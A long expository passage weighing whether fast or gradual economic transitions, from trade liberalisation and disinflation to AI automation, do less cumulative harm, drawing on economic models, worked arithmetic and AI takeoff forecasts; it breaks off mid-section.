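# Does a faster technological transition cause less cumulative harm than a slow one?

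## What is being compared when two transitions differ only in speed?

Economic changes sometimes make whole kinds of work unnecessary, as when machines take over a craft, a trade agreement lets in cheaper goods, or a government stops subsidising an industry. The transition is the period from the arrival of the new technology, trade regime or policy until people and institutions have adjusted to it. Much of the harm comes through displacement, which means losing a job because nobody demands the work any longer, regardless of the worker's conduct.

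Advocates of speed claim that a shorter transition causes less cumulative harm for the same total change, while gradualists claim that a longer one does. Economists have long argued over this, mostly about tariffs and the conversion of planned economies to markets, and artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Gavin (1993), in *Unemployment and the Economics of Gradualist Policy Reform*, observed that little of the dispute was about what a reformed economy should look like. People who agreed on that still disagreed bitterly about how to get there.

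Cumulative harm is harm added up over the whole transition and over everyone affected. Peak harm is the harm at the worst moment. Suppose layoffs raise unemployment by ten percentage points for two years in one region, and by four points for five years in another. Both regions had twenty point-years of extra unemployment, but the peak in the first was two and a half times as high. The peak matters in itself when severe enough harm can cause a further failure, such as a town's only bank failing or a government losing its majority. But the case for speed is about total harm, so a high peak does not refute it.

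The total must also include harm that continues after the last layoff. Someone who loses a job in the second year of a two-year collapse may earn less for the next fifteen years, so the transition can last much longer than the layoffs.

A fair test of speed needs two transitions with the same end point and total displacement but different durations. Real cases rarely meet that standard. If one town loses 30 percent of its jobs in two years and another loses 5 percent over twenty, the first will almost certainly suffer more, but nobody can tell from the pair whether the speed or the size of the loss is the reason.

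Theorists can hold everything except speed fixed by assumption. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which automation eventually takes over a fixed share of tasks. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve towards that share and is fastest at the midpoint. The peak flow of newly displaced workers equals the final share multiplied by a speed parameter and divided by four. If automation will eventually take over 20 percent of tasks, doubling the speed from 0.2 to 0.4 a year raises the peak flow from 1 to 2 percent of workers a year, but the number of people displaced over the whole period stays the same.

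That result is about the peak. Displacing workers at twice the rate for half as long displaces the same number in total, so cumulative harm rises only if something else makes each displacement worse. In this model, that is mainly congestion, the fall in each displaced worker's prospects when many look for work or retraining at once. The fast and slow economies therefore automate the same share of tasks but can leave different numbers of people permanently out of the labour force. So "the same end point" has to mean the same amount of automation, or of tariff reduction, without assuming that people fare equally well.

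Holding displacement equal ignores attrition, the shrinking of a workforce when people retire or leave voluntarily and are not replaced. A firm that contracts over twenty years can make much of the reduction through attrition and so displace fewer people. When that happens, the slow transition differs in total displacement as well as speed, and anyone comparing it with a fast one should report both differences.

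### Four things called speed

A technology can improve quickly while firms take it up slowly. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models rapid AI adoption with one parameter for the growth of AI's capability and another for its diffusion among firms. It notes that slow diffusion gives institutions time to absorb the displacement.

Conversely, slow technical progress can lead to fast displacement. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a firm hands work to AI once the risk-adjusted cost of doing so falls below the cost of a human worker. That cost can decline smoothly for years with little visible effect, then cross the threshold and set off an abrupt restructuring. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) derives a related result for industries where some firms employ only people and others use only machines. In these industries, a change in AI capability can eliminate the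 human-only firms all at once. Both results are theoretical, and total displacement would be more gradual if the threshold differed from firm to firm.

Levy Yeyati treats the speed of adoption as the combined result of many firms' decisions about how hard to push AI into their operations. On this view, liability rules, sector standards and the timing of public procurement can change that speed within limits.

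Governments control a different speed, the pace at which they remove protection. In Gavin's model, a government can abolish a subsidy overnight or phase it out, and workers then decide when to leave the subsidised industry and where to look for work. Workers may therefore move gradually even after an overnight reform. The economist Michael Mussa argued in a 1982 paper, which Gavin takes as a starting point, that under ideal market conditions it is best to change the policy at once and let the private economy follow at its own pace.

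People also say "faster" when they mean "sooner". Postponing a tariff cut by five years changes when it starts but not how long it takes. The delay does give notice, so a school-leaver can avoid training for a doomed trade. Notice and length are easy to confuse. *Shock Versus Gradualism in Models of Rational Expectations* (1997), an International Monetary Fund paper, compares removing an import tariff immediately, as a surprise, with removing it gradually on a timetable announced in advance. The policies differ in notice as well as speed, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to speed alone.

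### Takeoff speed and timeline

Writers on AI use separate terms for when the change happens and how fast it happens. A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a given level of ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes the two as related but distinct.

One can expect human-level AI within two years, followed by decades of modest effects, or expect it in thirty years, followed by an upheaval lasting weeks. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold something like the first view. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra proposes to measure takeoff by its effects on physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old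 human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures speed differently, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's forecast at the time was about three years. The blog cautions that a takeoff specialists call slow may still feel very fast to everyone else. It also notes that "could automate" refers to what the AI is able to do, while actual automation has to wait for firms to adapt it to particular jobs and supply the machinery. A three-year takeoff therefore does not imply a three-year transition in the labour market.

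Forecasts of when a transition begins and how fast it proceeds can move independently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the two separately. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, put the median date for the full automation of coding at mid-2032, with a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its dates forward, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. A further revision in mid-2026 shortened timelines slightly again but made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower, because the group began to account for the training needed before a software improvement takes effect.

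Timeline length and takeoff speed can each change without the other, but they may still be related, and there is some disagreement about how. Cotra expects a slower takeoff to go with a longer timeline. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the opposite argument, which it attributes to OpenAI's leadership, that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, partly because developers have had less time to accumulate spare computing power that could feed a sudden jump. These views may answer different questions. If AI progress is simply hard, both the timeline and the takeoff will be long, but that doesn't settle whether choosing to hurry now would make the takeoff slower.

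### A worked example

Some arithmetic with invented numbers helps to locate the disagreement over length. Suppose that D percent of workers lose their jobs in equal yearly portions over T years, so that D/T percent go each year. Let the harm from each year's displacement be c(D/T)^p, where c sets the scale and p sets how steeply harm rises with intensity. Each year of transition also costs a fixed amount f, for the uncertainty people live with and the plans they put off. Multiplying the yearly harm by T gives the total:

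fT + cD^p T^(1−p)

When f is zero, the effect of speed depends on p. If p is 1, the total harm is cD at any speed. Furusawa and Lai (1999) use an assumption of this kind in *Adjustment costs and gradual trade liberalization*, where every worker who changes sector pays a fixed cost, so the total rises in proportion to the number who move. If p is above 1, yearly harm is convex, meaning that it more than doubles when yearly displacement doubles, so a longer transition does less harm. If p is below 1, yearly harm less than doubles, and a shorter transition does less harm. That could happen if, say, a mass layoff brought in outside help that gradual dismissals would not.

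Now bring f back. Take D = 10, p = 2, and c and f both equal to 1.

| Length of transition | Workers displaced per year | Harm in each year | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 4 + 1 = 5 | 25 |
| 10 years | 1% | 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 25 |

The ten-year transition does the least harm. The five-year and twenty-year transitions do equal cumulative harm, but the peak is four times as high in the five-year one. Two people who agree on these facts would therefore rank those two transitions differently if one compared peaks and the other compared totals.

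The ranking is sensitive to f and p. If f rises from 1 to 4, the totals for five, ten and twenty years become 40, 50 and 85, so five years is best. If f falls to 0.25, they become 21.25, 12.5 and 10, so twenty years is best. If f stays at 1 but p falls from 2 to 1.5, the five-year total drops to about 19, slightly below the ten-year total, which stays at 20. For any p above 1 and any positive f, the best length is D((p−1)c/f)^(1/p). This length is proportional to D, so a change twice as large should take twice as long, at the same yearly pace.

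The dispute depends on two quantities that researchers can try to measure: how steeply harm rises with intensity (p) and how much harm each extra year adds (f). In practice, measuring the first means asking whether a displaced worker loses more when many others in the same place lose their jobs in the same year. If p is exactly 1, any positive f makes the shortest transition the best, and even if p is somewhat above 1, a large f favours a faster transition. An advocate of speed therefore does not have to believe that mass layoffs hurt each worker less than scattered ones. A gradualist needs more than evidence that p is above 1, because a large enough f can outweigh even a high p.

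*Shock Versus Gradualism in Models of Rational Expectations* gives one reason to think f is above zero. While a tariff is being lowered in announced stages, it distorts what people consume and save. If the phase-out lasts too long, the losses from this distortion may exceed the long-run benefit of removing the tariff.

The table simplifies by dividing displacement evenly across the years, which understates the total harm in every row. Displacement along an S-shaped curve is concentrated in the middle years, and this makes the total larger when p is above 1.

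### Harms outside the total

A single total doesn't show who bears the harm. Twenty-five units of harm may fall on one cohort of mid-career workers if spread over five years, but may also reach their children if spread over twenty. In Gavin's model, a phased reform helps the unemployed, who are the worst-off group, so someone who gives priority to the worst-off could prefer it even if total harm were somewhat higher. Levy Yeyati finds that fast adoption may raise long-run wages for those who stay in work while more people leave the labour force permanently, so wage statistics alone would show an improvement and miss the people who left.

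Whether people can recover also matters. The formula treats two units of harm alike even if one is a year out of work and the other is part of a career that never resumes. Levy Yeyati gives permanent exit from the labour force a heavier weight than unemployment. Without that extra weight, the model may no longer yield a best speed between the extremes.

A faster transition also brings the benefits of a new technology or trade regime sooner. If the technology is a medicine, more people die when it arrives a year later. One could count the gains missed through delay as part of f, which would favour speed. Their size depends on whether speed increases the total gains or only brings them forward. In Levy Yeyati's model, the final extent of automation is fixed, so faster adoption delivers the same productivity gains earlier, and each further increase in speed is worth less than the last.

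Catastrophes fit the formula badly because a society that does not survive has no later years over which to spread harm. Some dangers accumulate with each year spent in a given condition (state risk), which is a reason to move through it quickly. A shorter transition does not offer the same reduction in step risk, which comes from making the change at all, however long it takes.

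## Why might a short, severe transition do less harm in total?

In the worked example, a fast transition does less total harm when each extra year adds a lot of harm (a high f) or when crowding many job losses into one year makes each of them only a little worse (a low p). Delayed productivity gains and the added risk of catastrophe would both count towards f. The main economic arguments for speed, however, depend on how workers, investors and voters behave when they see a change coming, or fail to see it.

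### Leaving the pace to those who pay for it

Moving people and equipment between industries is expensive, and moving them quickly costs more. Mussa (1984), in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, showed that this alone is not a reason for a government to lower a tariff slowly.

Mussa's model economy consists of one protected industry and everything else. Workers change industry freely, but moving capital, which includes skills specific to a trade, costs money, and the cost of moving each additional unit rises with the pace of movement. An all-knowing planner would estimate what a unit of capital will earn over its life in each industry, and speed up the movement until shifting one more unit costs as much as it gains. All new investment would go to the rest of the economy at first, but the transition would still take years.

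Private owners who face a zero tariff make the same calculation with the same numbers. They pay the moving costs themselves, so they have no reason to rush. A lingering tariff inflates the price of the protected goods, which makes staying put look more profitable than it is, and owners move too slowly as a result. Owners already allow for the extra cost of moving quickly, so a phase-out in effect counts that cost twice.

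This is an argument for changing policy suddenly, and the adjustment that follows can still take decades. It therefore gives little support to the claim that mass layoffs over two years do less harm than scattered layoffs over ten.

The result also needs owners to forecast correctly and to bear the full social cost of what they do. Mussa went through ways in which this can fail:

| Departure from the ideal market | Pace after immediate removal of the tariff | Better policy |
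|---|---|---|
| Income taxes take part of the gain from moving | Too slow | Faster |
| Investors discount the future more heavily than society should | Too slow | Faster |
| Owners expect today's gap in earnings between industries to last for ever | Too fast | Slower |
| Owners expect the gap to close sooner than it will | Too slow | Faster |
| Firms ignore the effect of their foreign borrowing on the country's interest rate | Too fast | Slower |
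| Bankruptcies destroy organisations that were still worth something | Possibly too fast | Possibly slower |
| A minimum wage stops pay from falling | Depends on the case | Either |

Removing import barriers immediately is already the fastest ordinary policy, so "faster" here means temporarily subsidising imports. Mussa found no general presumption in favour of going either faster or slower.

Mussa also assumed that workers leave the protected industry only when some of them are unemployed there, and asked how much unemployment a government should tolerate to get them to move. If twice the unemployment moves twice as many workers, the best policy is to cut the tariff below its final level and then raise it again. If a little unemployment moves many workers, the best policy can be to reduce the tariff gradually. Mussa thought the latter reasonable where new workers and new investment respond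 strongly to small differences in pay.

Mussa also conceded a general case for gradualism, based on income losses. Phasing out protection slowly delays and reduces the losses of people tied to the protected industry, but it is less efficient. These people often invested in skills because government policy encouraged them to, and in principle the government could pay them directly. Mussa thought this was hard to do in practice without distorting incentives, and that slowing the reform was the compensation governments usually had available. This argument applies most to older, specialised workers in isolated towns with one dominant employer. He expected quick reform to cost workers less and benefit them more if they had general skills and lived in a large city.

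When a new technology displaces workers, the weak point in this argument is its assumption that people bear the losses their decisions cause. A firm that replaces its staff does not bear their lost earnings, and a displaced worker who adds to congestion in the job market does not bear the resulting losses to other job seekers. Mussa noted this exception, and Gavin later used it to argue for gradual reform.

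### What people do while they wait

When a reform is slow and announced in advance, people change their behaviour before it is complete. This is the mechanism in *Shock Versus Gradualism in Models of Rational Expectations*, where people forecast as well as the available information allows and plan their spending accordingly.

Suppose an imported good costs 100 on the world market and 120 with the tariff. If the tariff is permanent, buyers pay too much but gain nothing by waiting. If the government instead announces that the tariff will fall by two points a year for ten years, a household can buy the good for 120 today, 110 in five years or 100 in ten. It therefore puts off spending and saves more than it would under either the old tariff or free trade. Under a twenty-year phase-out, households would have a reason to delay purchases for twice as many years, and the full benefit of cheap imports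 would arrive later. The losses from a long enough phase-out could therefore exceed the gains from the reform. Immediate removal avoids the waiting only if buyers don't expect it.

Firms do delay purchases when they anticipate a change. In *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, Khan and Khederlarian studied the North American Free Trade Agreement, which removed tariffs in announced stages. Importers put off buying until each cut took effect and used up their inventories in the meantime. This suggests that the delay does less harm than the import figures imply, because a firm that draws on its inventory can go on supplying its customers, who may consume much the same as before.

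The argument is also weaker for technologies than for tariffs. Waiting out a tariff is wasteful for society because the extra price is only a tax, but waiting for a cheaper computer is not wasteful if computers really do take more resources to build now than they will later. So the analogy with AI holds best for restrictions that a government has promised to lift in stages, since firms might put off investments that were already worth making.

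### Credibility and the cost of lowering inflation

Economists have rarely measured how the total harm from a transition varies with its speed, but they have done so for disinflation, a fall in the inflation rate. Central banks usually cause disinflation by raising interest rates, which tends to cause a recession. The sacrifice ratio is the total output lost, as a percentage of a year's output, divided by the percentage-point fall in inflation. If inflation falls from 10 to 5 percent and the economy loses 9 percent of a year's output, the ratio is 1.8.

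Theory gives reasons to expect either result. John Taylor argued that lowering inflation slowly does less harm because firms and unions need time to revise wages they have already agreed. Thomas Sargent argued that a sharp break convinces people that policy has really changed, so they stop building high inflation into their wages and prices, whereas a gradual programme encourages them to expect a reversal.

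Ball (1994), in *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?*, tested whether faster disinflations lose less output, using episodes in rich countries between 1960 and 1991. The quarterly data cover 28 episodes in nine countries, and the annual data cover 65 in nineteen. He measured lost output as the total shortfall below a trend line drawn from output at the inflation peak to output a year after the trough. In the quarterly data, the fitted loss for each point of disinflation is 1.8 percent of a year's output when inflation falls by a quarter of a point per quarter, and 0.7 percent when it falls by a full point per quarter. The total loss from lowering inflation by five points is therefore about 9 percent of a year's output if it takes five years, and about 3.5 percent if it takes fifteen months.

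Individual cases vary widely around that line. Britain cut inflation by 11 points in just over three years from 1980, at a ratio of 0.3. West Germany took six and a half years to cut it by 6 points, at a ratio of 3.6. But Japan took three and a half years from 1980 to cut it by 5 points and lost almost nothing. Speed accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in the quarterly data and less in the annual data.

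Ball did not conclude that central banks should always disinflate quickly, because harm might rise more than proportionally with lost output, and nobody knew how steeply. His fitted figures give some idea of how steep the rise would have to be for slow disinflation to do less harm. The slow path loses about 1.8 percent of output a year for five years, and the fast one about 2.8 percent a year for one and a quarter years. If harm rises with the square of the annual loss (p = 2), the totals are about 16 for the slow path and 10 for the fast one. Even with the cube, the fast path does slightly less harm. If the ratio is reliable, this supports speed more strongly than the ratio alone does.

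Ball's result is limited evidence because his trend line assumes that output has fully recovered a year after inflation bottoms out, so his estimates leave out any permanent damage. He thought permanent losses would probably be larger where temporary ones were, which would preserve the ranking, but that is an assumption, and permanent losses matter most for displaced workers.

Luck can also produce the pattern. A fall in oil prices lowers inflation further without deepening the recession, so the disinflation looks both faster and less harmful. Ball tried to remove this bias by using only the differences in speed that came from how long each episode lasted. The estimate from quarterly data barely changed, but its margin of error grew so much that the estimate was no longer clearly different from zero. The estimate from annual data became larger and remained statistically significant.

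Two economists published objections alongside Ball's paper. Benjamin Friedman pointed out that central banks may reduce inflation quickly when they have reason to expect a small loss of output, in which case the small loss explains the speed. He also doubted that credibility lowered the ratio, since Germany's ratio in the 1980s was higher than Italy's. Stephen Cecchetti re-estimated the ratios with a method meant to separate monetary policy from other shocks. His figure for the United States was 8.4 or −0.5, depending on whether he assumed that shocks to output fade, and none of his estimates for any country differed reliably from zero.

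Neely and Waller (1996), in *A Benefit Cost Analysis of Disinflation*, showed that small changes in technique alter Ball's estimates considerably. Yates and Chapple, in *What Determines the Short-run Output-Inflation Trade-off?* (1996), used data from 43 countries and again found no benefit from gradualism. Money and Banking's *Managing disinflation* reports that faster disinflations still seem less painful, but so do those that start from higher inflation. High starting inflation leaves room for a large, quick fall, so the effects of speed and starting inflation are hard to separate. When Ball added the starting inflation rate to his quarterly analysis, the size of the fall stopped being a reliable predictor.

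Even fast disinflations did harm. According to *Managing Disinflations*, no central bank in the major economies studied had achieved a sizeable disinflation since 1950 without substantial sacrifice or recession. But Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Why monetary policy hits harder after big shocks*, found a low sacrifice ratio for the euro area's post-pandemic interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023. Forbes and co-authors, in a column reposted on Naked Capitalism as *The Post-Pandemic Disinflation* (2025), agreed that the ratio was low across many advanced economies but argued that the adjustment still hurt through high prices, which the ratio leaves out.

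On balance, the evidence suggests that fast disinflation does less harm than slow disinflation, but it rests mostly on correlations with an obvious rival explanation. The larger difficulty is applying it to workers displaced by technology. Disinflation does less harm when people change their expectations quickly, because firms that believe the central bank can revise their prices in a week. A typesetter who believes that typesetting is finished still has to learn another trade, which takes much longer.

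People deciding where to invest or train do care whether a reform will last, and the speed of the reform can strengthen or weaken their confidence that it will. Froot (1987), in *Credibility, Real Interest Rates, and the Optimal Speed of Trade Liberalization*, modelled how doubts about whether a trade reform will last distort spending and production. Mussa thought people might put off adjusting either because an aggressive reform looked too unpopular to survive or because a timid one looked like a sign of weakness. Jeffrey Sachs's case for rapid reform after communism was partly a bet that timidity was the greater danger.

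### Sudden losses and public compensation

A factory that sheds a few jobs each year rarely makes the national news, but legislators have to respond when half a million people lose their jobs in one month. If the response is generous enough, the sudden shock could do less harm in total, even if congestion makes each job loss worse at the start. This is the most direct way for p to be below 1.

American experience seems to fit the idea that governments respond faster to sudden shocks than to gradual ones. *Societal consequences of AI induced labour demand shocks* (2026) uses the China shock, the effect of rising Chinese exports on Western manufacturing, as the model for an AI transition in which politicians and markets respond slowly. The share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell by a third between 1990 and 2007. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that offers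 retraining and extended benefits to people who lose their jobs to imports, grew by less than one cent for each dollar of income lost to trade. In 2020, by contrast, Congress acted within weeks of the first pandemic closures, adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits and sending most adults up to $1,200.

The two cases differ in more than speed, though. Governments had ordered many of the closures in 2020 and were paying people partly to stay at home. Nobody could plausibly blame a waiter for losing his job. The shock also reached nearly every district at once, while import competition hit particular manufacturing towns. And legislators expected most of the jobs to come back, so they were funding temporary support. The extra $600 lapsed at the end of July, but a worker whose occupation has disappeared may need help for years after the news coverage has ended.

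Even the China shock is not a clear example of a slow transition. *Societal consequences of AI induced labour demand shocks* calls it large and rapid, yet it drew almost no targeted compensation. Perhaps it was still too slow to cause alarm, or perhaps a shock has to be broad as well as fast to draw compensation. A sudden, permanent loss confined to a few regions would help distinguish between these explanations, but the 2020 shock was neither permanent nor limited to a few regions.

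The help would also have to be substantial. Suppose congestion makes each job loss 40 percent more harmful in the fast transition, so that it causes 1.4 units of harm instead of 1. Compensation would then have to remove more than 0.4 units, or about 29 percent of the harm, beyond what it would have removed in the slow transition. Taxpayers fund the compensation, so total harm falls only if a loss spread across millions of people hurts less than the same loss concentrated on a few. That is probably true, but the taxpayers' loss still offsets part of the benefit.

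A government can also pay benefits automatically, so that help doesn't depend on a shock being noticed. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for relying on unemployment insurance, which already exists in all fifty states and responds to many kinds of shock. A laid-off worker can claim it whether she loses her job alone or with ten thousand others. The better such insurance works, the smaller the advantage of a shock that gets noticed, although ordinary unemployment benefits end long before a lasting loss of earnings does.

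### Warning the young

A trade that declines slowly may keep recruiting. Employers still need to replace some of the people who retire, wages hold up, and a nineteen-year-old sees job advertisements. A quick, obvious collapse might spare that person a wasted apprenticeship.

Suppose a trade has 1,000 workers spread evenly over forty-year careers, so that 25 of the original workers retire each year, and nobody quits early. If the trade loses 20 jobs a year, it lasts fifty years and hires five newcomers in each of the first forty. Of those 200 recruits, 150 lose their jobs in the final decade, and a clear warning would have helped them. If the trade instead loses 100 jobs a year and disappears in ten years, retirements cover only a quarter of the reduction. The faster decline keeps those 150 recruits from entering a trade in which they would lose their jobs, but it displaces 750 people who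 were already working in it.

If the same trade lost 25 jobs a year, it would close in forty years without hiring or dismissing anyone. Mussa recommended something close to this where skills are so specific that workers mostly stay until they retire. In that situation, he argued, there is little to gain from reforming faster than is needed to stop new people from training and new capital from coming in. He also observed that just announcing future tariff cuts immediately lowers the value of staying in the protected industry. A believable end date can therefore serve as the warning, without a fast decline.

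There is little direct evidence on whether abrupt endings steer students better than slow ones. The answer depends on how sensitive young people are to small signals. If a modest fall in pay or vacancies is enough to send them into other fields, they don't need a collapse to warn them. This sensitivity is also the condition under which Mussa's unemployment model favours gradual reform. If they notice only changes that make headlines, a fast transition has an advantage, but a well-publicised closing date would also get their attention.

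### Who argues this about AI?

Explicit defenders of a short, severe AI transition are hard to find. A 2025 commentary in Fortune comes closest. Its argument is that societies that resisted economic change, including Russia in the 1990s, suffered a backlash and then authoritarian rule, and that people must adapt to AI faster to avoid the same fate. But faster adaptation would shorten the transition without adding to the number of people displaced each year, and gradualists want it too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Covi Franklin worried about the lack of preparation, and wondered whether governments regard AI unemployment as too big to address until it arrives and would rather improvise, as they did in the pandemic.

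Others who write about AI and work tend to want more time. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray reports MIT FutureTech research in which AI improves across many workplace tasks with few sudden jumps, and presents this gradual pace as a chance for workers and governments to prepare. Anthropic goes further in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026). If AI became a general substitute for human labour and disrupted the economy faster than it could adapt, the company would want policymakers to consider the pace of the rollout itself, because the tools for redistributing income are imperfect. Mussa made a similar concession about tariffs in 1984.

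## Why might spreading the change out do less harm, and what do economic models find?

Suppose a company with 10,000 employees has to halve its workforce, and 7 percent of its employees retire or find other jobs each year. If the company stops hiring, it will have about 4,840 employees after ten years, without laying anyone off. If it has only two years and cuts 2,500 jobs in each, departures account for 700 of those jobs in the first year and 525 in the second, and the company has to lay off about 3,800 people. With five years and equal yearly cuts, it would lay off about 2,200.

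In the notation of the worked example, attrition lowers D, so a longer transition can do less harm even without congestion (p = 1).

Attrition slows when people have no other jobs to go to. If every employer in town is shrinking, departures might fall from 7 to 3 percent a year, and the company would still have nearly 7,400 employees after ten years without hiring. A hiring freeze also deprives young people of jobs they would have got, although they have not yet spent years learning the trade. And if a machine could do the work at half the cost today, keeping people on for ten years means ten years of needlessly expensive production, which counts towards f, the harm that each extra year adds.

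### Queues, savings and retirement

Congestion is a separate reason for going slowly. Suppose a local college can retrain 200 people a year. If 200 workers lose their jobs each year for five years, nobody waits for a place. If all 1,000 lose their jobs at once, 800 wait at least a year, 600 at least two, and so on, for a total of 2,000 years of waiting. If 2,000 do, the total is 9,000 years. Doubling the layoffs multiplies the waiting by 4.5, which corresponds to a p slightly above 2.

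Real congestion may be much milder, because the college could add places and many people find work without retraining. But the same arithmetic applies to anything that expands slowly, including the number of vacancies within commuting distance.

Slow change also gives households time to save. Most have little to fall back on. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites an estimate that the median American household had $1,714 in liquid wealth in 2010. A family that expects its income to fall in six years can pay off debts and put money aside, while one whose income falls next month has to cut its spending immediately or borrow, if anyone will lend to it.

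Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that limits on borrowing can make automation too fast even by the standard of economic efficiency. Suppose an investment in automation costs a group of workers $100 of income this year and brings them $110 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the investment is worthwhile, and workers who could borrow would agree. Workers who are behind on the rent and can't borrow may well prefer to keep the $100. The firm ignores this preference because it weighs present against future income at the market interest rate.

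In the quantitative version of Beraja and Zorzi's model, the best speed of automation is considerably lower than the one firms choose, and the best policy raises welfare by 4 percent. They find important gains from slowing automation even when the government already provides generous social insurance. The government in their model would slow automation even if it did not care about inequality. The argument would not apply, however, if displaced workers could borrow freely against their future earnings.

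Time also changes who is in the workforce. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2025) argues that how quickly an economy adjusts to a new technology depends on how specific people's skills are to particular jobs and how much it costs to acquire new skills. When older workers' skills do not carry over to the new work, much of the adjustment happens only as younger people who trained for that work enter the workforce.

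If about 2 percent of workers retire each year and newcomers replace them, only about a tenth of the workforce is replaced during a five-year transition, compared with more than half during a forty-year one. A government or firm that speeds up layoffs cannot also make workers retire sooner without causing much of the harm it wants to avoid.

### A model in which people give up

Levy Yeyati models congestion and permanent loss together, with AI as the technology. In his main example, 35 percent of workers start in routine jobs that AI will eventually take over. Adoption follows the S-curve described earlier, at a speed he calls κ (kappa). When κ is 0.15, adoption takes about 29 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final extent, and displacement peaks at 1.3 percent of the workforce a year. When κ is 1, it takes a little over four years, and displacement peaks at almost 9 percent.

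Displaced workers search and retrain until they either succeed or give up. They succeed at a rate of 20 percent a year and move into non-routine work. Those who give up leave the labour force and never return. The yearly rate of giving up, which cannot fall below zero, is:

0.02 + 0.12q − 0.15w

Here q is the rate at which workers lose their jobs divided by the rate at which people finish retraining, and w is the wage in non-routine jobs relative to its starting level. If workers lose their jobs as fast as others finish retraining (q = 1) and wages have not changed (w = 1), nobody gives up. If they lose their jobs twice as fast (q = 2) and wages have fallen by a tenth (w = 0.9), people give up at a rate of 12.5 percent a year.

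Faster adoption makes workers more likely to give up. It lengthens the queue, which makes searching more unpleasant, and it sends many retrained workers into non-routine jobs at once, which lowers the wage the others are retraining for.

In the slow economy, 6.8 percent of the working-age population permanently leaves the labour force, compared with 14.7 percent in the fast economy. Both economies displace the same 35 percent, so about 19 of every 100 displaced workers never return in the slow economy and 42 in the fast one. Permanent exits slightly more than double when adoption is nearly seven times as fast, which corresponds to a p of about 1.4.

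To find the best speed, Levy Yeyati then counts the output gained from automation and subtracts a penalty for each year someone spends unemployed. The penalty is five times as large for each year someone spends permanently out of the labour force. With these weights, the best κ is 0.36, which means adoption takes about 12 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Firms would go faster, because they do not bear the losses from the longer queue or from people giving up.

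The best speed of adoption is higher when people retrain more quickly. Levy Yeyati therefore recommends expanding retraining before displacement peaks and then letting adoption accelerate, rather than slowing adoption for its own sake. He also favours subsidies for firms that retrain their own staff, since those workers never join the queue for public retraining.

Several of these results follow from how he set up the model. It fixes the final extent of automation, which limits the gains from going faster. If faster adoption also led to further inventions, or let AI take over more tasks in the end, the best speed could be higher.

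The harm from going faster is bounded too, since no more than 35 percent of workers can lose their jobs. This conflicts with an assumption in Levy Yeyati's general proof that a best speed always exists, which is that each further increase in speed adds at least some fixed amount of unemployment, however fast adoption already is. Total unemployment would then grow without limit, which is impossible when the number of displaced workers is fixed. The best speed of 0.36 therefore depends on his chosen numbers, especially the heavy weight on permanent exit.

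His simulations also show permanent exit levelling off as the transition gets faster. It rises from 3 to about 11 percent of the working-age population as κ goes from 0.05 to 0.36, but only to 15 percent as κ more than triples to 1.2. Because most of the damage already occurs at moderate speeds, there is less reason to prefer a fast transition to a very fast one than the comparison between κ = 0.15 and κ = 1 suggests.

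The slow economy's advantage is much smaller in income than in participation. Workers' total earnings over a century are only 0.7 percent higher in the slow economy, and the fast economy is ahead for the first 76 years. The fast economy does much worse only if being permanently out of work is a serious harm beyond the lost pay. That view is reasonable, but it is a value judgment that the model cannot test.

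The retraining system in the model has no fixed number of places. A fifth of those waiting succeed each year, whether there are a thousand of them or a million, and congestion does harm only by discouraging people. Levy Yeyati chose the strength of that discouragement, the 0.12 in the formula, for illustration and hopes to estimate it later from differences between countries. He also leaves out how automation raises demand for the remaining human work, so wages fall too far in the model. He notes that this overstates the case for intervention.

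The model also doesn't show that actual adoption is too fast. Levy Yeyati sets the market speed at 0.90 for illustration, but the surveys of AI adoption he uses for calibration suggest a range of 0.3 to 0.6, which includes the speed he finds best, 0.36.

The best speed also depends on the age of displaced workers. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, assumes that older workers retrain at 60 percent of the rate of younger ones and give up more readily. The best speed then falls from 0.36 to about 0.28, partly because he counts an older worker's permanent exit as a greater harm. An ageing workforce could also be a reason to adopt AI sooner, since waiting means more of the displaced workers will be old. But with his typical values for rich countries, the benefit of starting early is only about 2 percent of the amount that would guarantee early adoption is better.

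### Workers stranded on islands

Lehr and Restrepo model the same problem without anyone giving up. Their economy consists of "islands", each representing a kind of work, such as data entry or making cheap clothing. A machine or a foreign supplier becomes able to do the work of some islands, and its price falls over time. People on those islands can keep working, but only for what the machine costs. If the machine's price falls by a quarter, so does their pay. Wages elsewhere rise because everyone can buy the islands' products more cheaply.

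In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers want to leave the affected jobs, but each has only a small, constant chance of doing so in any year. This represents the time it takes to find another job or learn new skills. Lehr and Restrepo infer the chance from what happened to people who held those jobs at the start. Those people bore most of the fall in pay for routine work, which suggests that few of them moved to better-paid jobs. The implied chance of leaving is 2.7 percent a year for routine jobs in the United States after 1985, and 1.8 percent for manufacturing jobs that faced Chinese competition after 1991.

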